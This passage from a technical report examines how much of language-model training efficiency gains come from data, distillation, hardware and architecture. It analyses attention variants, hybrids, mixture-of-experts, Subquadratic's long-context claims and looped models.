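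Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also points to AI companies' spending on data. He says Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and labels, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories.

He bases this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han have since run an experiment of this kind, using one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the oldest to the newest data gave a gain of 12.0, and moving from the oldest to the newest recipe gave 3.7.

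The datasets changed a great deal over those years. OpenWebText, from 2019, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, consists of pages that a trained classifier picked out of far larger web scrapes because they should improve a model.

The 2019 recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest architectural gain in Gundlach's account. The two studies agree that later changes to the model have brought little at small scale. Patel and Han expect architecture to contribute more in larger runs, and data filtering less. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model can absorb it and loses more from the repetition that strict filtering causes. Much architecture work also went into keeping large runs stable and within the chips' memory,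 which brings almost no measurable gain in a model small enough to train without these problems.

Adding the data gain to Gundlach's 3,360, or multiplying the two, would not give total progress, because the studies measured performance differently. Patel and Han scored their models on question-answering tests, for which well-chosen data helps a lot. Gundlach's team and the 2024 study behind the 22,000 used loss on fixed texts, where such data probably helps less. In the forum discussion, a co-author of Gundlach's study warns against using its results to judge whether data or algorithms did more to improve models' abilities.

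Estimates of the gain from data alone also differ. Gundlach's literature review cites a tenfold gain for one carefully filtered 2024 dataset, but finds that most earlier web datasets are within a factor of three of one another.

Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger model, can lower the apparent compute much further. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, a roughly 33-fold gain.

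The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Training both models would take 103% of the original compute, and the distilled model would be slightly weaker. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to catch up with an existing model much more than the compute needed to train the first model at a new level. It may account for part of the high catch-up rates, though some studies excluded distilled models and still found rapid progress.

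### Core algorithms since 2018

The improvements that remain after setting aside data, distillation and scale may be quite small. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that changes to the core learning algorithm (the architecture, optimizer, tokenizer and similar parts) have raised training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction separately.

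Byrnes bases his limit on rough numbers: 2 to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach's team tested, and perhaps 2 for newer methods that they did not test. The upper ends multiply to 9. Byrnes says that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. His earlier limit was 3 to 5, which he raised after readers objected.

One of those readers had listed more than a dozen techniques that recent DeepSeek and Kimi models use but Gundlach's tests leave out, and credited the Muon optimizer alone with a factor of about 2. Byrnes added some of these examples to his revision. The reader also noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matches two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so better data could explain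 the difference. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that separates the two explanations.

In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure, guessing that progress was cutting the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. He wrote that frontier companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. A fourfold gain each year for seven years would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable for algorithms alone.

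The disagreement could be partly about dates. Amodei offered 4x a year as the current rate and said progress had probably sped up since 2020, when his team estimated 1.68x a year. Byrnes replied that even a cautious reading of the passage implies a total gain of at least 3,000x over the seven years.

The two figures also cover different things. Amodei's examples include running a model more efficiently on existing chips, and he introduces his factor of 4 just after noting that the older figure of 1.68 leaves out efficiency and hardware. If the 4 includes cheaper hardware, dividing it by 1.3, the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar that Byrnes takes from Epoch AI, leaves about 3. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 a year from public recipes and datasets. The remaining factor of about 2 would have to come from sources outside their experiment, such as larger scale,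 synthetic data, reinforcement learning, better use of chips and unpublished methods. These sources are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes at a frontier company.

Some of the apparent gain may also be double counted. Byrnes imagines a company that runs its chips at 60% utilisation, then buys more and drops to 40% because communication becomes harder. When its engineers restore the 60%, they make training 1.5 times faster, but anyone who multiplies that 1.5 by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice. In a reader's list of large training runs, published utilisation stayed between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025, which supports the idea that such work mostly prevents losses.

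The two numbers are therefore compatible if Amodei was counting nearly everything that makes a given result cheaper. A speed-up claimed for a new architecture belongs in Byrnes's narrower category, so comparing it with the fourfold rate would make it look more ordinary than it is.

### From GPT-2 to nanochat

One well-documented case shows that a large saving can have many sources. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built nanochat, a small open project that trains a language model to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. He estimates that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later, training with nanochat takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and costs $73.

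Training time therefore fell 56-fold, chip-hours 224-fold and cost about 590-fold. Cost fell more than chip-hours because the price of a chip-hour dropped from $8 to about $3. None of these ratios measures the reduction in arithmetic, since the two kinds of chip work at different speeds.

Byrnes suggests how the cost reduction, rounded to 600, might break down.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
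|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Calculated from a general trend of 30% a year over seven years |
| Core algorithms | 5 | Guess |
| Software optimisation | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |
| Product | 600 | Close to the ratio of Karpathy's two costs |

Only the product of the four factors is directly connected to the two training runs. The hardware factor is a market-wide trend, not a comparison of these two chips, and Byrnes chose the other three to fit the total. He presents the breakdown as a check that his view is possible and says he did not examine it closely.

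Other values fit equally well. In his version, algorithms and data together save a factor of 40, which leaves 15 for hardware and software. Patel and Han's combined gain for 2019 to 2025 was only about 15, which would leave 40 for hardware and software. Their tests and training budgets differed from his, so their figure does not refute his.

In either version, a company could truthfully advertise "GPT-2 performance at one six-hundredth of the cost" even though an improved architecture accounted for only a small part of the saving. If improvements to all core algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 5, Byrnes's figure, someone who kept the 2019 design but used today's chips, software and data could train the same model for about $365.

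### How rare large architectural gains have been

In Gundlach's account of 2012 to 2023, the transformer is the only new architecture that improved training efficiency more than tenfold. Mixture-of-experts designs have come closest since. Gundlach's team estimates their gain at twofold, although the studies in the previous section that reported sevenfold and 20-fold gains suggest that recent versions do better at scale. By Byrnes's count, a tenfold gain over current transformers would match the combined gain from all public improvements to the core algorithm since 2018. A thousandfold gain would be almost three times the transformer's 352-fold gain over the LSTM, which is itself an extrapolation to a large training run.

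Published work may make such gains look rarer than they are, because frontier companies keep many methods secret. The occasional 10-fold improvements that Amodei mentions could include architectures that outsiders have never seen. He does not name them, so they could equally be improvements to data or software.

Small tests are also hard to interpret. In Gundlach's smallest comparison, the complete modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, so a modest gain in a small run does not rule out a large one in a larger run. A tenfold gain over a well-tuned modern transformer at the scale of that comparison would exceed the whole measured advance from LSTMs to today's standard design. No single component in those tests even doubled efficiency, so a weak baseline, better training data or an uncounted teacher model is a more likely explanation for a tenfold gain than a second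 advance as large as the transformer.

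## Architectures that do less arithmetic per token

Some designs reduce the arithmetic per token by replacing attention with a less computationally intensive operation. Mixture-of-experts designs instead split the feed-forward network so that each token uses only a small part of it. The largest advertised improvements, up to 1,000-fold, are for attention. In ordinary pretraining, however, attention's comparisons between tokens make up only a small share of the arithmetic, so even removing them entirely would reduce the total only slightly.

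### Why attention cost grows with the square of text length

A transformer layer represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the width of the layer. Attention multiplies this vector by three matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The layer then does the following for each token:

1. It compares the token's query with the key of every token up to that point. Each comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results.
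2. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It exaggerates differences, so one well-matched token can receive nearly all the weight.
3. The layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. A fourth matrix then processes the sum.

The first token requires one comparison, the second requires two, and the last of n tokens requires n. The total is n(n + 1)/2, which is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

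The rest of the layer does the same amount of work on every token, however long the text is. In a standard layer, the four attention matrices hold 4d² parameters and the feed-forward network holds 8d². At two FLOP per parameter, the forward pass costs 24d² FLOP per token. A comparison costs 2d FLOP, and adding the weighted value costs another 2d. Since a token has n/2 earlier tokens on average, this comes to 2nd FLOP per token. Dividing 2nd by 24d² gives the cost of the comparisons relative to everything else:

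n / (12d)

For both parts, the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the ratio also holds for training.

### The ceiling on the gain

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s is. For attention, this limit is 1 + n/(12d). The table applies the law to a layer of width 8,192, assuming that time is proportional to arithmetic.

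| Text length in tokens | Cost of comparisons relative to the rest | Speed-up if comparisons were free | Speed-up if they were 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.083 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 131,072 | 1.33 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| 12,000,000 | 122 | 123 | 110 |

The first row is the closest to normal practice, since *Every Attention Matters* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual text length in pretraining at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Attention's comparisons took about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pretraining, so reducing that arithmetic to zero would have sped up training by a factor of 1.02.

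Developers train on longer texts mostly in a short stage near the end. Suppose a model with layers of this width trains on 20 trillion tokens in texts of 8,192 tokens, then on one trillion tokens in texts of a million. The last trillion tokens would take about a third of the arithmetic. Eliminating the arithmetic for the comparisons would speed up the whole run by a factor of about 1.6.

### Linear attention and state-space layers

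Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The output for token t is then a plain sum over earlier tokens s, in which each value vₛ counts in proportion to the dot product of qₜ and kₛ. Without the softmax, the layer can do the multiplications in a different order. It first combines all the keys and values into one matrix S, then multiplies S by the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here vₜkₜᵀ is a table of every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key, and oₜ is the output. S works as a fixed-size memory that the model updates and reads once per token, so the arithmetic per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

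Unlike the update in an LSTM, this one is simple enough for chips to process many tokens in parallel during training.

If the memory only ever adds, old material accumulates and obscures what comes later. Lightning Attention, the version Han and colleagues use, multiplies the old memory by a fixed number γ at every step:

Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

With γ = 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 37% after 100 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. State-space layers, which come from control theory, use a similar rule. Mamba-2, a widely used state-space layer, calculates a new γ for each token, so the model can learn to keep its memory through a long aside and clear it when the subject changes.

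Gated DeltaNet also removes outdated entries. Its rule, as Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give it in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, is

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer calculates αₜ and βₜ, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. Suppose a text puts Ana in room 12 and later moves her to room 30, and both sentences produce the same key, a vector of length 1. Plain linear attention would answer a query about Ana's room with the sum of the two values. In Gated DeltaNet with βₜ = 1, the term in brackets erases what the memory held under that key and the last term writes the new value, so the query returns only room 30.

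All of these layers lose exact retrieval. If each key has h numbers, at most h keys can be at right angles to one another, so a single memory can hold at most h values without overlap. In Olmo Hybrid, a model discussed below, h is 96. A directory of 10,000 names would far exceed that, and a query for one name would return a blend of several entries. A model has many such memories, but their total capacity does not grow with the text. Han and colleagues found that linear attention matches standard attention on most tasks but does worse at retrieval. They add that models without standard attention often fall behind as they get larger and texts get longer.

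The small memory makes answers cheaper to produce, which is the main commercial reason for such designs. Standard attention has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens. For a text of 32,000 tokens, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that the basic form of attention needs 512 mebibytes per layer for this, compared with about 1 mebibyte for Gated DeltaNet.

### Sparse attention

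Sparse attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, but fully compares each query with only some of them. In the simplest form, sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the last few thousand tokens. Newer versions first use content to select the tokens likely to matter, then apply ordinary attention to those.

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2025, uses a small component called an indexer to select which tokens to attend to. Verdict reports that it cut the cost of long inputs enough for DeepSeek to roughly halve its prices. According to SoylentNews, the indexer still scores every query against every key, so its computation also grows with the square of the text length. For example, if scoring a pair of tokens took a twentieth of the computation that full attention uses, the total computation for attention could never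 fall by more than a factor of 20.

Sparse attention keeps the original keys and values, so it can in principle retrieve any fact in the text exactly. It fails when the selection step misses the token that contains the answer. This risk is greatest for tasks that need many scattered facts. The memory for keys and values also grows with the length of the text.

### Hybrids

A hybrid model replaces full attention in most layers with a mechanism that does less arithmetic. If it does this in three of every four layers, a quarter of the comparisons between tokens remain, so the arithmetic for attention falls by at most a factor of four. That arithmetic still grows with the square of the text length.

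Qiao and colleagues tested which layers of a hybrid retrieve earlier information. They took trained hybrids with equal numbers of full-attention and lower-compute layers, and limited one type at a time to about the last 2,000 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions in long documents much worse, while limiting the lower-compute layers had little effect, even for Gated DeltaNet, whose memory could in principle reach back to the first token.

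In a second experiment, the team hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier to identify that fact from each layer's output. Accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the model.

The lower-compute layers affected how quickly the full-attention layers learned to retrieve. Hybrids with large sliding windows learned retrieval more slowly than those with small ones. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to make the full-attention layers use tokens from further back.

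### Do hybrids train faster than transformers?

The most thorough comparison comes from Merrill and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Olmo 3, the institute's earlier transformer, uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. The team replaced the sliding-window layers with a version of Gated DeltaNet and called the result Olmo Hybrid.

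They first trained small models of both designs on the same data, in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Each was measured at five points, from 10 to 160 training tokens per parameter. The team then fitted this scaling law to each design:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A sets how much loss comes from having too few parameters, and B sets how much comes from having too few tokens. When the team let all five constants vary, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the designs, and the exponents α and β were statistically indistinguishable. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals did not overlap.

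The 12% difference in B leads to a larger difference in the number of training tokens needed. To reduce the term B/D^β to the same value, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens ((94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22)). This estimate is sensitive to the fit. The closest ends of the two intervals give a factor of about 1.1, and the farthest ends give about 3.0.

The team's projection to larger runs is even less certain. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 below the transformer's, with an interval from 0.14 below to 0.06 above. The transformer could therefore be equally good or slightly better at that scale.

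The full-size run is stronger evidence. The institute trained Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters, on about 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings as the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer. After allowing for Olmo Hybrid's slightly higher parameter count, these are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 1.9. Olmo Hybrid also processed tokens at least as fast as Olmo 3 in early tests, so elapsed time should fall by about as much as compute.

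This saving came from the hybrid learning more from each token, which reduces D in the formula for training time rather than the arithmetic per token. The Amdahl ceiling does not limit this kind of gain. The saving did not come from reducing the compute for attention, since the layers the team replaced had a window of only 4,096 tokens and already needed little compute.

At the end of pretraining, Olmo Hybrid was ahead in mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind in code and general question answering. After midtraining, it led in all five main groups of tests but remained very slightly behind on two additional ones.

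Merrill and colleagues have a theory of why such a layer should learn faster. They treat language as a very large number of separate tasks, some common and some rare. Standard transformers have difficulty with tasks that require updating a state step by step, such as following the value of a variable through a program. They can approximate such a task by memorising many cases, but this takes more parameters and examples. In the team's formulas, a more capable layer lowers B but does not change the exponents, as in the fitted results.

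The theory can account for the measured difference only if such tasks are common. If each one takes a transformer ten times as many tokens, and the hybrid handles all tasks efficiently, about 20% of all tasks would have to be of this kind. Merrill and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis for further work.

Han and colleagues, who developed the Ring-linear models, also found an advantage for hybrids. They fitted curves of loss against compute for standard transformers and for hybrids with Lightning Attention, and the hybrids had lower loss throughout. Designs with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer did well at high compute, so the team used that ratio in the larger of its two models. They do not convert the advantage into a compute-equivalent gain. They also report that linear attention's savings become pronounced only beyond about 8,000 tokens, which is consistent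 with the Amdahl calculation.

The Ring-linear report also claims a 50% improvement in training efficiency. That figure comes from better software for 8-bit arithmetic, which raises hardware utilisation and would count as a compute-equivalent gain of 1 (no gain).

Qiao and colleagues found no such advantage in a June 2026 study. They compared a transformer that uses full attention in every layer with six hybrids, three with sliding windows and three with Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They trained the models on texts of 16,000 tokens, with 100 to 1,000 training tokens per parameter. They then fitted scaling laws to the smaller models and projected them to 0.48 billion parameters, where the loss curves of all seven designs closely overlapped. The designs differed at first in how well they predicted text in long documents, but converged with enough training.

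The disagreement may be partly about how close two loss curves must be to count as overlapping. A gap that is hard to see on a graph can still mean a useful saving in training tokens. In Merrill's study, the final losses of the 7-billion-parameter models were 2.17 and 2.14. By that study's fitted law, a 0.48-billion-parameter model trained on 48 billion tokens would need about 1.4 times as many tokens to lower its loss by the same 0.03.

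Model size could also contribute. Merrill and colleagues project that the token saving grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. Qiao's team trained recurrent hybrids of only up to about 0.1 billion parameters, where the saving might be very small.

The share of linear layers is a less likely explanation, because Han and colleagues found an advantage even with equal numbers of linear and full-attention layers. The more capable memory in Olmo Hybrid can't be the full explanation either, because Lightning Attention has the simplest update rule of the three.

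Han's team lowered the training loss of its hybrid by about 0.04 just by changing how the decay rate γ varies across the parallel units of a layer. That reduction is about as large as the advantage Merrill and colleagues project for the hybrid at 10²² FLOP. A poorly chosen decay rate could therefore hide the benefit of hybrids in a study, while a poorly tuned transformer could exaggerate it. Together, the results make a gain of up to about twofold in training plausible, but they don't support a tenfold one.

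On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at 64,000 tokens, and Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 with the same method of extending text length. Removing Olmo Hybrid's position encoding raised its score to 85.0. Qiao and colleagues also improved performance on long texts by removing position encoding from full-attention layers. Merrill and colleagues credit the Gated DeltaNet layers for Olmo Hybrid's improvement over Olmo 3. Qiao's results suggest that replacing Olmo 3's large sliding windows may instead have forced the full-attention layers to learn retrieval sooner. Nobody has tested this explanation on Olmo Hybrid.

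### Subquadratic and the thousandfold figure

Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, announced in May 2026 that it had removed the quadratic cost of attention. Its *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) describes the method as sparse attention whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. The company offered a model, SubQ, that could read 12 million tokens at once. Its chief technology officer, Alex Whedon, said that DeepSeek's selection step was still quadratic and that hybrids gave only "a scalar benefit", meaning that they cut the cost by a constant factor. One engineer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or the AI equivalent of Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder was convicted of fraud.

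Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (June 2026) claims that the model reduces attention compute by a factor of 64.5 at a text length of one million tokens and by up to nearly 1,000 at 12 million. It also says the model processes 0.13% of token pairs at 12 million tokens, which corresponds to a factor of about 770. Scaling 64.5 in proportion to text length gives about the same factor.

Both numbers describe only part of the model. In the table above, cutting the comparisons a thousandfold speeds up a layer of width 8,192 by a factor of 110 at 12 million tokens, but by a factor of only 1.08 at 8,192 tokens.

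Subquadratic hired Appen, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, to check its claims. In May, *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) compared Subquadratic's attention code alone with FlashAttention-2, a standard program for dense attention, on an Nvidia B200 chip.

| Text length in tokens | Dense attention (trillion FLOP) | Subquadratic (trillion FLOP) | Reduction |
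|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 142.1 | 18.1 | 7.9× |
| 256K | 568.4 | 36.1 | 15.7× |
| 512K | 2,273.8 | 72.3 | 31.5× |
| 1M | 9,095.2 | 144.9 | 62.8× |

When the length of the text doubles, Subquadratic's arithmetic doubles and that of dense attention quadruples, as the company claimed. Extrapolated to shorter texts, this trend leaves no saving at about 17,000 tokens, which is longer than the texts in most pretraining. The method that Appen measured would therefore save no arithmetic in the main part of an ordinary training run.

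At one million tokens, Subquadratic's code took 0.381 seconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, a ratio of 56. This ratio depends on the baseline. FlashAttention-2 dates from 2023, before the chip existed, and by Appen's FLOP count it ran at about 425 trillion FLOP per second, roughly a fifth of the chip's 16-bit peak. Dense-attention code that ran twice as fast would reduce the ratio to 28 without changing the FLOP counts.

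In retrieval tests at 128,000 tokens, the May model found a single hidden fact every time. On the three tasks with several competing keys, its accuracy fell from 96% to 83% to 68% as the number of keys rose. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh call this decline normal for the test. They would have needed to run the same model with dense attention to find out how much of the decline came from sparse attention.

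*Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, June 2026) reported 100% accuracy at 1 and 2 million tokens and 98% at 6 and 12 million. The test used the easiest kind of retrieval task, finding a single fact, and had 50 samples at each length. A smaller "nano" variant produced the results at 6 and 12 million tokens, so those results do not apply to the model that scored 89.7% on a coding test.

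Appen's evaluators used the model over the internet and did not see its parameters or training data. For the speed measurements, they also had the source code of the attention routine, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*.

The June announcement also disclosed that Subquadratic had started with an existing open-weight model, replaced its dense attention with the sparse version, and continued pretraining on about one trillion tokens of long documents and code. This is a sensible way to build a long-context model on a small budget. However, the total compute must include what the original developer used, as with the teacher model in distillation. Adapting an existing model also does not reveal how much compute is needed to train the architecture from scratch.

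Will Depue, an independent researcher and former OpenAI employee, told The Next Web that the company may have built something useful, but that the public evidence did not justify its claim to have solved the quadratic bottleneck. The article, *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI*, also gives the company's comparison of running costs on one long test, which were about $2,600 with Anthropic's top model and $8 with SubQ. This 325-fold difference is between the prices of using two different models, and does not measure the cost of training either.

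The company released its next model, Savant, to the public on 2 December 2026. Savant reads up to four million tokens, a third of the length announced in May. Whedon told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to very long inputs before the company went further (*Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, 2026).

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 575 times fewer FLOP per attention layer at four million tokens and 23 times fewer at 128,000. These figures cover the stage in which a model processes its input, and they include attention's matrices but not the feed-forward network.

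Other numbers in the announcement support the claim of near-linear scaling in practice. Savant takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token when given one million tokens and 45.00 seconds when given four million, so four times the text takes 4.4 times as long. It also scores 92.6% on the full set of RULER tasks at four million tokens, which is better evidence of retrieval than the single-fact test. However, the company ran the RULER test itself.

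Subquadratic says the savings extend to training, because it can train directly on texts of several million tokens. This is credible for such texts, where dense attention would account for most of the computation. A model that learns mostly from ordinary web pages would not necessarily save as much, because few of those pages are nearly that long.

### Mixture-of-experts

In most training runs, the feed-forward network accounts for much more of the arithmetic than the comparisons in attention, so reducing the network's arithmetic can save more. In a mixture-of-experts layer, such as those in Beam, a router sends each token to only a few of the network's experts.

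The router holds one learned vector per expert. It scores each expert by taking the dot product of that expert's vector and the token's vector, then selects the experts with the highest scores. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token. The router adds very little computation. With 256 experts and token vectors of width 4,096, it has about one million parameters per layer.

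Without correction, routers tend to favour a few experts, which then receive more training and are chosen even more often. Developers used to add a penalty to the loss for uneven use. A newer method, which the Ring-linear models use, adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's routing score. The training software raises the bonus of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many.

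The larger Ring-linear model has 104.2 billion parameters, of which 7.4 billion are active for each token. The router selects only 8 of 256 experts (one in 32), but one in 14 parameters is active because every token also uses the attention layers and other shared parts. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, while the loss also depends on the total, because the additional experts let the model store more than a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) with 7.4 billion parameters.

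As with Beam, the gain has to be measured by comparing models at equal loss, not by the ratio of total to active parameters. Han and colleagues report a gain of up to sevenfold, but this does not independently confirm the sevenfold gain found by Tian and colleagues, because Han's team used Tian's scaling laws to design their model. The factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues used covers progress only up to 2023, and the gain probably increased after that, as designs moved to more and smaller experts and training runs grew. Of the architectural changes since the transformer, mixture-of-experts has the best evidence for a gain well above twofold.

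The first drawback is memory, because the cluster has to store every parameter even though each token uses only the active ones. At 16 bits each, Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take up about one terabyte, compared with 47 gigabytes for a dense model with the same active size. Training takes several times more memory because the optimizer keeps additional numbers for every parameter. With Adam, a standard optimizer, a common arrangement uses 16 bytes per parameter, or about 8 terabytes for a model of Beam's size.

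The experts then have to be spread over many chips, and tokens have to travel between them. In a model shaped like the larger Ring-linear, a token's vector of 4,096 numbers takes up 8 kilobytes. Sending it to eight experts on other chips and bringing back the results moves about 130 kilobytes. Over 31 mixture-of-experts layers, this adds up to 4 megabytes per token in the forward pass. The backward pass sends gradients along the same routes.

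Uneven use causes further delays. If one chip's experts receive twice the average number of tokens, the other chips wait for it to finish. Even with perfect balance, each expert in this design receives only 256 tokens from a batch of 8,192. Chips run most efficiently on large blocks of arithmetic, so such small portions lower utilisation.

In the small multilingual models described earlier, going from one expert to 32 lowered utilisation by a factor of 1.62. With the same fall in utilisation, a sevenfold compute gain would make training 4.3 times faster. Better software can recover some of the loss. Han and colleagues raised their larger model's training throughput by 57% through several changes, including merging the steps that sort tokens by expert, reducing memory use and processing larger groups of tokens at once.

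Developers have largely accepted these drawbacks. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Trinity Large and Beam are all mixture-of-experts models, and so is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The News International's *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI*. A speed-up measured against a dense transformer therefore usually overstates the gain over current practice. Hybrids, which mix attention with recurrent layers, are also spreading. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 among recent examples.

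## Models that reuse their layers and train on selected data

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes each token through the same block of layers several times. It stores few parameters and uses most of them repeatedly, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which stores many parameters and uses few of them on each token.

One of the largest recent efficiency claims concerns a looped model, although looping does not in itself reduce training compute. In May 2026 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence reported that its HRM-Text model competes with open models trained with 96 to 432 times as much compute. The company's own tables suggest that the architecture accounts for a factor of about two. Most of the rest comes from the training data, the training objective and the choice of models for comparison.

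### What a repeated layer is worth

An ordinary 20-layer transformer has a separate set of parameters for each layer. A looped version might have two layers at the start, a block of four in the middle that runs four times, and two at the end. It still does 20 layers of arithmetic per token but stores only eight layers of parameters. The rule C ≈ 6ND holds if N counts each parameter every time the model uses it. Looping therefore saves memory, but it saves training compute only if the looped model learns more from the same amount of arithmetic.

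Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, tested this with models of exactly this kind. They trained 116 models that ran the middle block one, two, four or eight times, always with a total depth of 20 layers, and fitted one scaling law to all of them:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters outside the loop, N_rec is the number inside it, and r is the number of passes. The exponent φ measures how much the repeated passes help. Four passes through one block would be as good as four separate blocks if φ were 1, and the extra passes would add nothing if φ were 0.

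The fitted exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, four passes through a block are equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks (4^0.46) but require as much arithmetic as four. In the team's example, a four-pass model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

At equal compute, the four-pass models had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary transformers. The gap was 0.061 in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest main runs, so it did not close with scale. At the compute of the largest main runs, a gap of 0.06 means that an ordinary transformer could match the four-pass model's loss with roughly half the compute, according to the team's fitted curve for ordinary transformers.

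Better loop designs can narrow the gap with ordinary models. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the model's internal state from one pass to the next, raised φ to 0.65. Some two-pass models then matched or beat the ordinary ones, but the ordinary models did not have hyperconnections.

Skipping the backward pass for the earlier loops also lowered the loss, but it did so by saving about 30% of the compute per token, which allowed training on more text. Each repetition became less useful, as shown by the fall in φ to 0.38.

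Loss on web text may understate the value of looping for reasoning. In earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models did worse on loss and factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning tests. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems at their scale, so the question remains open.

### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

HRM-Text grew out of a much smaller model that solves puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe two small transformers that run at different speeds, an idea they took from the brain. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters. A fast module f_L updates its internal state z_L several times, and then a slow module f_H updates its own state z_H once:

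z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once per cycle

Here x is the puzzle. In many recurrent networks, the state soon settles and further passes change it little. In HRM, each update of z_H changes the problem the fast module is solving, which should keep the later passes useful.

Training such a network normally requires storing every intermediate state and running the backward pass through all of them. HRM's backward pass covers only the last update of each of its two modules. One forward pass in the puzzle experiments has six updates, so the backward pass skips four of them. Each forward update takes two FLOP per parameter and each backward one takes four, so the total falls from 36 to 20 FLOP per parameter of one module, a 44% reduction. Memory use also no longer grows with the number of updates.

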